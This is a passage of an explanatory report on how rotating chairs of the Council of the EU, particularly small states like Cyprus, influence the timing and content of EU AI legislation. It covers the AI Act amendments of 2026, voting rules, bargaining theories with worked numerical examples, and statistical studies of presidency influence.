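# How small states and rotating presidencies shape the content of international AI rules

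## What is being decided, and which offices rotate

From January to June 2026 Cyprus chaired the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. Cyprus has 982,966 inhabitants by the count used for Council votes, about 0.2% of the EU's population, and no large AI company. In those six months the Council amended the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans some practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This is the ninth prohibition in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

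Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, speaking for her own government, described the result as "a testament to the Cyprus presidency's commitment" in the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* of 29 June 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had submitted the proposal on 19 November 2025 (General Secretariat of the Council, *'I/A' Item Note*, 2026), six weeks before Cyprus took over the presidency. The text then needed the support of the Parliament and a large majority of governments.

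Governments negotiate many AI rules in bodies whose chair rotates among countries. How far can a small country use its turn as chair to change what the rules say, and how does its influence compare with that of the Commission, large states and companies? The answer depends partly on the procedure, which gives the chair control over some things but not others.

### How an EU law is made

Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union (*Provisions on the Institutions*), only the Commission can propose an EU law, with few exceptions. The Council, the Parliament or a citizens' petition can ask for a proposal, and the Commission must explain why if it refuses, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Political pressure can also come from the European Council, a separate body of heads of state and government that sets the EU's general direction but does not legislate.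 In October 2020 its members asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* on AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

The Council and the Parliament then work on the proposal separately. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through it article by article. Questions the experts cannot settle go to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, and from there to ministers. The Council usually ends this stage with a "general approach", the position its members agree on before they negotiate with the Parliament. A parliamentary committee prepares the Parliament's position, and one of the committee's members, the rapporteur, leads the Parliament's negotiators.

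The Council and the Parliament must adopt an identical text. They mostly reach one in trilogues, which are closed meetings of representatives of the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. The EU treaties don't mention trilogues. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, traces them to the German presidency of 1994 and counts 973 meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, when 86% of proposals passed at first reading. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. The Council and the Parliament must still formally approve the deal, but an amendment at that point would reopen the talks, so in practice the wording becomes final in the trilogue.

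The AI Act took just over three years to go from proposal to the Council's final vote, and seven countries held the presidency in that time. The 2026 amendments took seven months, during which two countries held the presidency.

### Votes, and what makes a state small

The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, at least 55% of member states, meaning 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so if only three oppose a law, it passes even when they hold more than 35% of the population.

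The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the EU's population for 2026 at 452,162,974 and the 65% population threshold at 293,905,933. A law can therefore be blocked by four or more states with a combined population of at least 158,257,042, or by any 13 states, since only 14 would then remain in favour.

Cyprus has very little weight on the population test. Germany has 85 times as much, and it would take 161 states the size of Cyprus to block a law by population alone. On the count of states, Cyprus equals Germany, and this is where its vote can matter. Germany, France and Italy together hold 46.8% of the population but cannot block a law until a fourth state joins them, and Cyprus could be that state just as Spain could. If Germany, France and Slovakia are opposed, they need both a fourth state and another 662,553 people. Cyprus would supply both, but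 Malta, with 574,250 people, would be too small. The five most populous states hold 66% of the population and still need ten more governments to pass a law, while the 13 least populous can block one together with 9.6% of the population.

In most votes, Cyprus's vote does not decide whether a qualified majority forms, and holding the chair brings no additional vote. Any larger influence has to come from persuasion, alliances or the powers of the chair.

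In this report, a small state is one with few votes, few officials and a small market relative to the others in the negotiation. Officials matter before a body votes, because someone has to read each draft and attend each meeting. Votes matter when the body decides. A large market matters after adoption, because companies adapt their products to the rules of markets they are unwilling to leave. Which states are small also depends on the negotiation. For example, the Netherlands, seventh in the Council by population, is small beside the United States and China at the United Nations. Within the Council, Austria has 2.0% of the population and Bulgaria, the next largest, has 1.4%. The 13 states from Bulgaria downwards are small by any definition, while Sweden, Portugal and Belgium, at between 2% and 3%, are borderline.

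### What the presidency does

The rotating presidency is the six-month turn in which one member state chairs the meetings of the Council of the EU. Its ministers chair the ministerial sessions, and its officials chair most of the bodies beneath them. The *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (General Secretariat of the Council, 2018) puts the number of working parties and committees that need a chair at about 200, though some have permanent chairs. A later Council explainer gives 150 working groups. Providing the chairs is a heavy load for a small civil service, but the General Secretariat, the Council's permanent staff, helps with briefings, legal advice and drafting.

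An incoming presidency presents its calendar of Council meetings seven months before its term and circulates draft agendas at least a week before the term begins. It also writes an 18-month programme with the other two members of its "trio", a group of three successive presidencies. Once in office, it decides how often a working party meets on a proposal and when the proposal is ready for the ambassadors. Other governments have some checks on this control, because the Council settles procedural questions by simple majority and any government can force an item onto the provisional agenda of a ministers' meeting if it asks 16 days ahead and the documents are ready.

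The presidency also drafts compromise texts, which are redrafts it circulates to bring governments closer together. Working parties hold no votes, so the chair listens, gathers written comments, perhaps takes an informal poll, and then sums up. A compromise text is usually the next step. To prepare one, the chair can meet delegations one at a time and learn what each will accept, which no other government can do as thoroughly. The General Secretariat shares the drafting, and the handbook describes its role as covering both the wording and the content of compromises.

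Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, distinguishes scheduling power, which is control over whether, when and for how long the Council discusses an issue, from proposal-making power, which is the ability to shift the content of an agreement by writing the text. He argues that other governments have little reason to resist a chair's choice of priorities, because it does them little harm, but ample reason to resist a biased text, because it leaves some of them worse off. He finds clear evidence that presidencies can exercise both powers, at least to some extent and under certain conditions.

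The Council of the EU describes its rotating presidency as an "honest broker" that may not favour its own preferences. The presiding country sends a separate delegate to state the national position, and the Council's handbook warns that a chair who states it personally will lose authority. But the handbook also says that each presidency sets political priorities for its six-month term, and that suggesting a compromise "inevitably means that political choices have to be made".

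In trilogue, the presidency negotiates for all 27 governments. Its mandate is the chair's summary of the ambassadors' discussion in Coreper, and the chair comes from the same presidency. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise?*, considers trilogue the one setting where the presiding state has a special advantage in getting its own preferences into a law, because it can return with a hard-won deal that the other governments would be reluctant to reopen.

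### What it lost in 2009

The Council presidency dates from the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, whose founding treaty gave the chair to each government in turn regardless of size. Terms lasted three months until the Treaty of Rome doubled them. Each government's turn came every three years when there were six members and comes every 13 and a half years now that there are 27. In the early decades the Commission brokered most deals. According to Häge's history, the chair's role grew after 1965, when France boycotted the Council and the Commission lost credibility as a mediator, and then grew steadily as the Community took on new subjects and members.

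By the 2000s the presiding country also chaired the European Council, so a small state's prime minister ran the summits of EU leaders for six months. The Treaty of Lisbon ended that in 2009. The European Council now elects a president for two and a half years, renewable once. The president, currently António Costa, may not hold national office. The High Representative for foreign affairs took over chairing the Foreign Affairs Council and most of its working parties. The rotating presidency kept the chair of the trade bodies listed in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009* (2009), including the working party on goods with both civilian and military uses.

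Vaznonytė concludes that the presidency lost its influence over what the leaders discuss and much of its visibility abroad, but kept its role in managing legislation. That role covers the AI Act.

### Who has held it

*Council Decision (EU) 2016/1316* (2016) fixed the order of presidencies of the Council of the EU up to 2030, almost five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. No government got its turn because of its views on AI, although the Commission can time a proposal to fall under a particular presidency. The population shares below are for 2026.

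| Term | Presidency | Share of EU population | Step on the AI Act in that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2021 | Portugal | 2.38% | Commission proposes the Act |
| Jul–Dec 2021 | Slovenia | 0.47% | Talks within the Council |
| Jan–Jun 2022 | France | 15.18% | Talks within the Council |
| Jul–Dec 2022 | Czechia | 2.42% | Council agrees its general approach |
| Jan–Jun 2023 | Sweden | 2.34% | Parliament adopts its position |
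| Jul–Dec 2023 | Spain | 10.86% | Trilogue deal |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | Belgium | 2.63% | Council gives final approval |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | Hungary | 2.11% | Act enters into force |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | Poland | 8.29% | First eight bans start to apply |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | Denmark | 1.32% | Commission proposes the amendments |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | Cyprus | 0.22% | Council position, trilogue deal and adoption of the amendments |
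| Jul–Dec 2026 | Ireland | 1.20% | Ninth ban starts to apply |
| Jan–Jun 2027 | Lithuania | 0.64% | – |
| Jul–Dec 2027 | Greece | 2.30% | High-risk duties start for stand-alone systems |

### Chairs outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The chair of its ministers' committee passes to a new member state every six months in alphabetical order, but the specialist committee that negotiated the treaty elected its own chair, a Swiss official. The United Nations General Assembly elects a president each year, and the post rotates among five regional groups. The president usually appoints two ambassadors to lead the talks on a particular text, and any member state can sponsor its own resolution.

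The G7 chair rotates yearly among seven large economies in a fixed order, so a small state never holds it. The G20 chair also changes yearly, but it moves among groups of countries, and the members of each group decide who takes it. In the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that adopted AI principles in 2019, governments appoint a secretary-general for five years, while the drafting committees elect their chairs. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have no charter. A government offers to host, as South Korea, France and India have since done, and the host writes the first draft of the declaration.

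### Five steps

Writing a rule and getting others to live by it takes five steps, and the same actor seldom leads at all of them.

1. Raising the issue means getting a problem onto the agenda of a body that can make rules. In the EU the Commission holds the formal right to propose, and governments, the Parliament, companies and campaigners try to persuade it.
2. Setting the timetable means deciding when and for how long that body deals with the matter. In the Council this is mainly the presidency's job.
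3. Drafting the text starts with the Commission's proposal. The presidency redrafts it for the Council, the rapporteur does so for the Parliament, and the trilogue merges the versions.
4. Deciding belongs to the Council, by qualified majority, and to the Parliament. Here the presiding state has its ordinary vote and no more.
5. Carrying the rule abroad covers its spread to other countries, which political scientists call policy diffusion. EU rules spread when companies apply them everywhere or when other governments copy them, a pattern with its own name, the Brussels effect. Neither route runs through the presidency, and a market of under a million people gives companies little reason to change a product.

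## Theory: how a chair could change an agreed text

The presiding state has no extra vote in the Council and no legal privilege in drafting. Häge (2016), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, points out that neither the EU treaties nor the Council's rules of procedure give the presidency an exclusive right to call meetings, set agendas or amend a Commission proposal. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, described the office as a responsibility without power, and Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, quotes him as typical of an older, sceptical literature. Any power the chair has depends on the other governments accepting it. Political scientists disagree about why they do, and each explanation implies a different answer to when a small state in the chair could change a law.

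### Why governments give a chair powers it could abuse

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), Jonas Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, describes three ways that talks break down when nobody leads them. In an agenda failure, too many issues compete for attention, or coalitions shift with each aspect of an issue so that every proposal loses to another. In a negotiation failure, governments hide what they would settle for, because a state that reveals its limits has no concessions left to trade. If they all do this, the talks can collapse even though there was a deal that everyone preferred to no deal. In a representation failure, a group has to bargain with an outsider, as the Council does with the Parliament, but has nobody to speak for it.

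A chair can prevent all of these. It sets the order of the agenda, speaks for the group, and brokers deals by writing a single text for everyone to work on. It drafts this text from its private talks with each government, which Brussels negotiators call "confessionals".

A chair can also use its private information and control over the talks to serve its own government. Tallberg assumes that chairs act opportunistically, helping the group find the range of possible deals and then steering it to the one they like best. He expects them to have more room to do this under majority voting than under unanimity. He also expects states that rotate the chair to give one another more latitude, because each will get a turn.

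In *Through the Needle's Eye*, Warntjen (2007) doubts that governments would keep tolerating each other's gains from the chair in return for their own turn. A government that has already had its turn gains nothing by continuing to tolerate the others, and it will probably be out of office before its country chairs again. With 27 members, six months of gains would also have to outweigh the losses from 26 other terms. He argues instead that governments tolerate the chair because they kept it weak, giving it a short term and no monopoly on drafting and leaving its privileges out of the treaties.

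Mareike Kleine's *Informal Governance in the European Union* describes a different role for the chair. The Council could often outvote a reluctant government, but it usually seeks consensus, on the understanding that a government under unmanageable pressure at home deserves some accommodation and might otherwise fail to apply the law. Kleine calls this the norm of discretion, and it tempts governments to exaggerate their troubles.

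Somebody therefore has to judge which pleas are sincere. In her chapter *Knowing the Limits*, Kleine rules out a fixed penalty for claiming an exception, since nobody can know in advance how large it should be. She also rules out courts, because their authority rests on applying rules consistently, and letting a state off is a political decision. Another government can judge if it gains nothing from the concession. If the chair's government wants a strict law but still recommends softening it for a reluctant neighbour, the only plausible reason is that it believes the neighbour's difficulty is real. A chair that wanted a softer law anyway could make the same recommendation without believing this.

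For Kleine, a chair's authority depends on where its government stands on the proposal under discussion, so it can have authority on one proposal and none on the next. For Tallberg, the authority comes with the office. Häge's review of this research treats the two theories as complements. Kleine's explains why the chair hears pleas, drafts compromises and calls votes. Tallberg's explains why governments also let the chair run the calendar or represent them, which Kleine's does little to explain.

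### Control of the calendar and control of the text

Häge distinguishes between the chair's scheduling power and its proposal-making power. Scheduling power has a basis in the Council's rules of procedure, and in practice the chair exercises it by allocating scarce time and space. Häge describes how the working parties together request more meeting rooms and interpreters than the Council has, and one official in the presiding country's mission to the EU allocates them. Proposal-making power rests only on custom. No rule gives the chair's compromise text priority over one from another delegation, but governments work from the chair's text as long as it seems fair or a rival text seems hopeless.

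A chair uses the calendar to advance its priorities (the files it cares about) and the text to advance its preferences (what those files should say).

Other governments can tolerate the chair's priorities, but a biased text is worth the trouble of a counter-proposal. A file that the chair neglects is delayed by six months at most, and a government that forced it onto one agenda would still struggle to get it through every level of the Council against the chair's will. Governments also benefit collectively from letting the chair set priorities, since a chair works harder on the files it likes.

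Sometimes a delay also changes the content. In early 1999, while chairing the Council, Germany postponed the adoption of a directive on recycling old cars, although governments had informally agreed the text under the previous presidency. Tallberg reads this as abuse of the chair, and according to Häge's summary Germany used the time to gather a blocking minority. Kleine uses the same directive to argue that other governments make a chair drop files on which they cannot trust it. The two readings differ on who wanted the delay, and the stall alone is not enough to show which is right.

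### A worked example

How much a chair can gain from writing the text depends on whether others can rewrite it. A small example with invented numbers, based on the kind of model Warntjen uses, illustrates this.

Seven states are negotiating how strict a law should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideals are 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90. Current law is 0, and a new text needs five votes. Each state votes for whichever option is closer to its ideal, so it supports a new text that is less than twice its ideal. The state at 40, for instance, votes for a text of 79 because that is 39 points from its ideal, while current law is 40 points away.

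| The state that wants | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| votes for any text below | 20 | 60 | 80 | 100 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Suppose nobody can amend the chair's text, and a failed vote leaves the law at 0.

- A chair that wants 80 would like to propose exactly 80. That wins four certain votes (50, 60, 80 and 90), while the state at 40 is indifferent. At 79 the state at 40 votes yes, which makes five. The chair gets almost 80.
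- A chair that wants 30 proposes 30. Every state except the one at 10 prefers this to current law, so it passes with six votes.

The same states hold the same views in both cases, but the law is almost 50 points stricter in one than in the other.

Now suppose any five states can replace the chair's text with another. A text survives only if no five states want to move it in the same direction.

- At 79, the states at 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60 all want a lower number, and they have the five votes to cut it. They lose their fifth vote once the text is down to 60, because the state at 60 is then satisfied.
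- At 30, the states at 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90 all want a higher number. They lose their fifth vote once the text reaches 40.
- From 40 to 60, neither side has five votes, so only these outcomes are stable.

The chair at 80 therefore proposes 60, and the chair at 30 proposes 40. The difference between their proposals shrinks to 20 points. Asking for more is risky. If the chair at 80 insisted on 70, the five laxer states could replace that with anything the state at 60 prefers to 70, including numbers just above 50.

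When a chair's preferred outcome is the midpoint between the states' positions, the result is the same whether the chair shapes the text or the states simply compromise, so an observer could not detect the chair's influence. Tallberg therefore studied presidencies whose governments stood at one end of the debate.

The chair's influence also depends on the voting rule and on current law. If four votes were enough, a majority could change any text except one at 50, the middle state's position, so the chair would gain nothing. If all seven states had to agree, the state at 10 would reject anything from 20 upwards, and the chairs at 30 and 80 would both end up just below 20. Tallberg's expectation that majority voting helps a chair therefore holds here when five votes are needed, but not when four are enough and others can amend. If current law already stood at 45, no five states would agree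 to move it either way, whoever held the chair.

Formally, the Council resembles the version with amendments, since any government can offer another text and ask for a vote on it. Warntjen criticises Tallberg for treating the chair as if it could make take-it-or-leave-it offers. *How the Commission uses the Council Presidency to maintain its influence* (van Gruisen and Crombez, 2021) explains that the Commission comes closer to that position, but only under the consultation procedure, where the Council needs unanimity to change the Commission's text. The AI Act went through the ordinary procedure, which gives the Commission no such protection. The presidency comes closest to making such an offer in trilogues, because the other governments cannot easily reopen a deal with the Parliament.

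### What going first is worth

The state that proposes first has an advantage even when others can make counterproposals, because delay leaves states worse off. Warntjen adapts a model from David Baron and John Ferejohn, two theorists of legislatures, in which n states divide a sum of money and m votes are enough to pass a proposal. If the first proposal fails, a state picked at random makes the next one.

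Before that draw, each state can expect 1/n of the money, which delay reduces to δ/n, where δ is a number slightly below 1. The opening proposer can therefore buy m − 1 votes at δ/n each, give the remaining states nothing, and keep

1 − δ(m − 1)/n.

If seven states are dividing money, five votes are needed to pass a proposal and the discount factor δ is close to 1, the proposer keeps about 3/7 of the money, three times an equal share. For the 15-member EU, Warntjen puts the chair's share at nearly half, or seven times an equal share. The advantage disappears if the decision must be unanimous.

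In this model, the size of the chair's country hardly matters. Luxembourg, which had the fewest votes of the 15 member states, needed eight partners, while a larger country could manage with seven. Under today's qualified majority, Cyprus and Germany could each manage with 14 partners and would keep 13/27 (48%) of the money.

A chair can win any government's vote in a budget negotiation by offering it money, but in a negotiation over regulation, such as AI rules, it has to find governments with similar views. Some governments may prefer current law to any change. Warntjen therefore expects chairs to have a smaller advantage in regulatory negotiations.

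### What only the chair knows

The example so far assumed that every state knows what the others want. In practice, governments bluff, and the chair can detect some of the bluffs in the confessionals. The other states lack this information, which makes it harder for them to amend the chair's proposal.

Suppose the chair at 80 proposes 70. The five laxer states would like to cut this to just under 60, but the new text would then need to win a vote against current law. The state at 10 would vote against it, leaving four votes, so they need one of the strict states. Both strict states have announced that they would rather have no law than one below 70. This is a bluff, and the state at 90 has told the chair so in confidence. If the others believe the announcement, they will expect any cut to defeat the law. The states at 40, 50 and 60 prefer 70 to no law, so they vote for 70, and the chair gains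 ten points because the other states could not check the announcement.

Häge describes the same advantage in general terms. Other governments cannot tell whether a lopsided text serves the chair or is the only one that will pass. But they know where the chair's government stands, and they discount what it tells them accordingly. In the example, they have good reason to doubt a chair at 80 that says nothing below 70 will pass. They would be more inclined to believe a chair at 40 that said the strict states would walk out below 55, because that news is bad for the chair. A chair is most credible when it argues against its own interest, which is also when it has the least to gain from being believed. This applies Kleine's argument about pleas for concessions to the whole text.

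### Why the honest broker norm binds

The honest broker norm could work through self-interest. A presidency handles many files at once, and if it cheats on one, governments may stop confiding in it on the others and start writing counter-proposals. The norm could also work because officials believe a proper chair is impartial and want to be one. Tallberg presents this second view as a rival to his own theory. On that view, a chair persuades others through the legitimacy of the office and pays little attention to private gains. Niemann and Mak (2010), in *(How) do norms guide Presidency behaviour in EU negotiations?*, treat the choice between such explanations as an open research question.

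A single case seldom shows whether a chair is a sincere broker or a calculating one. Either would have done what Germany did during its 2007 presidency, when, according to the research Häge reviews, it gave up its own accommodating line on Russia and worked for a common position that more critical eastern members could support.

The norm does not fully constrain the chair. When an earlier German presidency tried at the last minute to bring a pollution-control directive closer to German standards, other governments resisted fiercely, but parts of the change still ended up in the law. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, likewise find that negotiators in climate talks outside the EU let a chair mediate only when they trust her competence and good faith.

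### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories disagree most sharply about small states and about chairs whose governments are outliers. Kleine contrasts her theory with a power-based theory, drawn from Randall Stone's work on the International Monetary Fund, in which large states would ignore an unwelcome judgement from a small state's chair.

| Theory | When a chair can move the text | What an outlier in the chair does | Whether size matters |
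|---|---|---|---|
| Tallberg | On any file, within the limits of the voting rule | Pulls the text towards its own position | No, since authority comes with the office |
| Warntjen | On any file, but modestly | Gains only what a large enough coalition will accept | Hardly |
| Kleine | Only when it has no stake in the concession it recommends | Keeps the file off the agenda | No, since its position on the file decides |
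| Power-based | When a large state presides | Gets its way if it is large | Yes |
| Norm-based | Rarely, because it tries to be neutral | Sets its own view aside | No |

The EU's 1993 directive on working time fits Kleine's prediction. Britain had serious reservations about the proposal, and when it took the chair in 1992 it neither moved the proposal forward nor tried to rewrite it. Six presidencies handled the proposal before governments decided whether to outvote Britain or accommodate it.

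If outliers often behave like this, the files decided under a given presidency will be those on which it already agreed with the majority. The final laws will then sit close to the chair's position even if the chair changed nothing. Häge raises this objection to studies that compare outcomes with governments' positions.

The Commission could create the same pattern. In van Gruisen and Crombez's model, the Commission sometimes gains by holding back a proposal until a like-minded government takes the chair, and their data on the ordinary legislative procedure fit that prediction. A convincing test of a presidency's influence therefore has to include proposals that stalled and separate what the presidency wanted from what the Commission and the majority already wanted.

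## Statistical studies of EU Council presidencies

A different government chairs the Council every six months, so researchers can compare the Council's work under successive governments, or a country's results while presiding with its results as an ordinary member. They have used large data sets to test whether the Council gives more attention to subjects the presiding government cares about, and whether the finished laws come closer to what that government wanted. The evidence on attention is stronger than the evidence on the laws.

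### Attention and finished files

Warntjen (2007), in *Steering the Union*, studied environmental law from 1984 to 2001 and concluded that presidencies steer the Council's legislative activity towards their national priorities. His thesis, *Through the Needle's Eye*, explains the method. He took the records of 10,466 proposals for binding EU law in all fields from a Commission database, then counted the environmental proposals on which ministers reached agreement at first reading in each six-month term. Because a presidency that inherits more pending proposals has more chances to reach agreement, he compared this count with the number pending. To gauge how much each government cared about the environment, he calculated the share of its parties' election manifestos that dealt with the subject, weighting each party by its cabinet posts.

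The average presidency settled 20% of the pending environmental proposals, with a range from none to 45%. Chairs whose parties had written more about the environment in their manifestos settled more, even after Warntjen controlled for how much the other governments cared at the time and for the chair's own position on environmental regulation. Manifestos are a rough measure, because parties write them for voters at home and may not stress a subject on which all their rivals agree. But the count of pending proposals includes those that stalled, so this study is less open than most to the objection that researchers see only the laws a chair chose to finish.

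Häge measured attention by the time that working parties spend in meetings. The Council's secretariat gave him lists of 78,959 meetings from 1995 to 2014. He removed those that were not working parties, added up the half-day slots in 17 policy areas, and calculated each area's share of the total for every month except August. After taking out the long-run trend, he divided the remaining variation into a part that changed with the presidency, a part that followed the months of the year, and a remainder. The presidency's share of the variation is

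σ²(presidency) / [σ²(presidency) + σ²(month) + σ²(remainder)],

where each σ² is the variance from that source. If chairs merely worked through an inherited agenda, this share would be close to zero.

A typical presidency raised or lowered the share of meeting time spent on research by 37% of its average level. The change was 29% in telecommunications and in development aid, 28% in fisheries, and above 10% in most other areas. Telecommunications is the area in which the Council later negotiated the AI Act. If it normally took up 3% of meeting time (an invented figure), one presidency might give it 3.9% and another 2.1%.

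Häge calls this a "hoop test". A finding of no difference between presidencies would have refuted the idea that chairs direct the Council's attention, but the difference he found does not prove it, because he did not measure what each chair wanted. A crisis that filled one half-year would produce the same pattern in his data. His use of shares does remove the effect of any lull that affects all areas alike, such as the slow months after a European Parliament election. In *Doing the Same With Different Results*, Kočí and Antal (2024) list those months among the circumstances that a presidency cannot control.

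In environmental policy, which Warntjen studied, the presidency explained none of the variation in meeting time. Häge suggests this is because one working party handles nearly all internal environmental law and by convention meets every week, so the chair has little meeting time to add or withhold. His result and Warntjen's are compatible if a chair that cares about the environment uses the same weekly meetings to finish more files. Total meeting time does not show which files the working party discussed.

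A third source of evidence is the programme that each presidency publishes for its term. Häge thought the programmes varied too much in length and style to compare by counting words. Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, instead hand-coded those from 1997 to 2017. She found that some subjects held a steady place in the programmes while others rose and fell sharply, and that the best explanation for a subject's prominence was its importance to the presiding government. Programmes show only what governments intend, but her earlier thesis, *Many Policies, Little Time* (2018), also compared the same 40 programmes with the laws adopted over those years, sorted into 16 topics. She concluded that the presidency still had some influence on both the agenda and legislation after the Lisbon Treaty took away its role at leaders' summits.

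Other bodies also affect the timetable. Van Gruisen, in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, examined 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012 and found that the Council reached a first agreement sooner when three successive presidencies had a common agenda, so some of the credit for speed belongs to the trio. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025), using data on EU legislation from 1999 to 2024 and interviews with officials, found that heads of government regularly name specific laws in their summit conclusions and try to start, speed up or unblock them. The presidency does not seem to influence the leaders' agenda in turn. Häge reports that Alexandrova and Timmermans found in 2013 that holding the presidency made no difference to what the European Council discussed.

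### How researchers score what governments wanted

To tell whether a chair changed a law's content, researchers need to know what each government wanted before the talks and what would have happened without the chair. Most studies use the same data set, from the Decision-making in the European Union (DEU) project. Its first version covers 66 Commission proposals that were pending in 1999 or 2000 and had caused some controversy. A second version adds laws from after the enlargements of 2004 and 2007.

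The project's researchers broke each proposal into the issues on which governments disagreed. For each issue, they asked experts to identify the two most extreme positions, which became 0 and 100 on a scale. The experts then placed every government, the Commission and the Parliament on that scale according to the political distance between their positions, and had to justify their placements. They also scored the outcome, the importance of the issue to each participant, and the position that would apply if the talks failed (usually current law).

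The scores can be compared within an issue, but comparing them between issues is risky. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, gives the example of Socrates, an EU education programme. On one issue, 0 stood for no funding and 100 for €2.5 billion. On another, 0 and 100 stood for the phrases "European Dimension of Education" and "European Education Area". A gain of 50 points therefore meant a large sum of money on the first issue and a change of wording on the second. Warntjen compares averaging the two with adding up a company's profits in several currencies without converting them.

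### The gain at the final stage

Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, started from a simple forecast of what the Council would agree without any help from the chair. This "compromise model" predicts a weighted average of the governments' positions:

predicted outcome = Σ(sᵢ × vᵢ × pᵢ) / Σ(sᵢ × vᵢ),

where pᵢ is government i's position, sᵢ the importance it attaches to the issue, and vᵢ its voting power. They measured voting power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which reflects how often a state's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. They then let the presiding state count for more than the formula gave it and estimated how much more would best fit the real outcomes. The chair did add to a state's bargaining power, but only in the final stage of decision-making.

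Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, measured the distance between each government's position and the outcome. He controlled for how extreme the position was, voting power, the legislative procedure and the voting threshold. Outcomes were closer to the position of the state that held the chair when the law was adopted. According to Warntjen, this result is statistically significant at the 10% level, a loose standard. Häge, in his study of working-party meetings, describes such effects as modest.

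Both studies compare distances across issues, a practice Warntjen criticises. For each issue, he instead tested only whether the outcome was closer to a government's position than forecast. He used forecasts from two models, the compromise model and the pivot model, because scholars disagree about whether the Council seeks consensus or bargains hard. The pivot model assumes that every state insists on its own position, so the law moves only as far as the least eager government whose vote is needed will accept.

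The seven invented states from the discussion of theory show how a chair's apparent influence depends on the model used for comparison. Their ideal points were 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90, current law was 0, and a text needed five votes. The pivot model predicts 40, the position of the least eager of the five states that want the strictest law. With equal weights, the compromise model predicts the average, about 51. If the states agreed on 45, the result would be closer to the position of a chair that wanted 80 than the pivot model predicted, but further from it than the compromise model predicted. If they agreed on 55, it would be closer than either model predicted.

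A government can also get a good result by luck, when a stronger actor wants the same thing. The forecasts already take the other governments into account. Warntjen added controls for whether the Commission and the Parliament were on the government's side, and for the procedure, the voting threshold, the importance of the issue and the country. After he dropped issues with too much missing information, 94 remained, with up to 15 governments on each and 1,381 observations in total. The table shows his estimates of how often a government does better than forecast.

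| Forecast | Commission on the government's side? | Ordinary member | In the chair at the final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot model | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Pivot model | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise model | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise model | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the chair makes a government without the Commission's backing about 16 percentage points more likely to beat the forecast under either model. The Commission's backing has a slightly larger effect, 18 points under the pivot model and 22 under the compromise model. The chair's advantage at the end appeared both in laws that the Council made jointly with the Parliament and in those on which it only had to consult the Parliament.

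Warntjen found no reliable gain for states that presided at the earlier stages, when the Commission introduced a proposal or when the Council reached its first-reading agreement. This fits poorly with the theory that a chair gains by writing the Council's text, since most of the redrafting inside the Council happens before that agreement. Warntjen infers that the advantage comes mainly from the chair's private information and from time pressure in the last phase of the talks.

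His method of dating the final stage weakens that inference. He assigned that stage to the country that held the presidency when the law was signed, which can be some time after negotiators have settled the content. This method would assign the final stage of the AI Act to Belgium, although the Council and the Parliament reached their deal during Spain's presidency.

### Budgets and aid

Two studies of areas outside ordinary lawmaking also found gains for the chair. According to Häge's review, Aksoy (2010) showed that states presiding during budget negotiations receive a larger share of EU transfers. Carnegie and Marinov (2017) showed that states use their term to direct more development aid to their former colonies.

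Money is easier to compare than policy positions, because a euro is worth the same in every negotiation. A chair also has less freedom to delay the yearly budget, which the EU must settle on a fixed calendar, than to shelve a directive, so the budget results are harder to dismiss as a product of the chair's choice of files. Häge still finds it puzzling that the other governments let the chair gain, since they can all see who benefits from a budget and a simple majority can overrule the chair on procedure. He suggests that the gains may be too small to be worth contesting, or that the chair may manage to hide them.

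These studies provide less evidence about regulation, where Warntjen's bargaining theory predicts a smaller advantage for the chair. The finding on aid also has little bearing on the smallest members, since most never had colonies, and Cyprus and Malta were colonies themselves.

### Why the files are not a random sample

The studies of content seem to contradict the case studies, most of which conclude that a chair has little influence on substance. A possible explanation is that chairs leave files they dislike to their successors, as Kleine's theory predicts for governments with unusual positions. The laws adopted under a chair would then suit it even if it had not changed their content.

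A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a deal on some file is within reach in every half-year, and events outside anyone's control put the text at either 40 or 60 with equal probability. The forecast would be 50. Half the governments want a law stricter than 60 and the other half want one laxer than 40, so either outcome is closer than the forecast to what half of them want.

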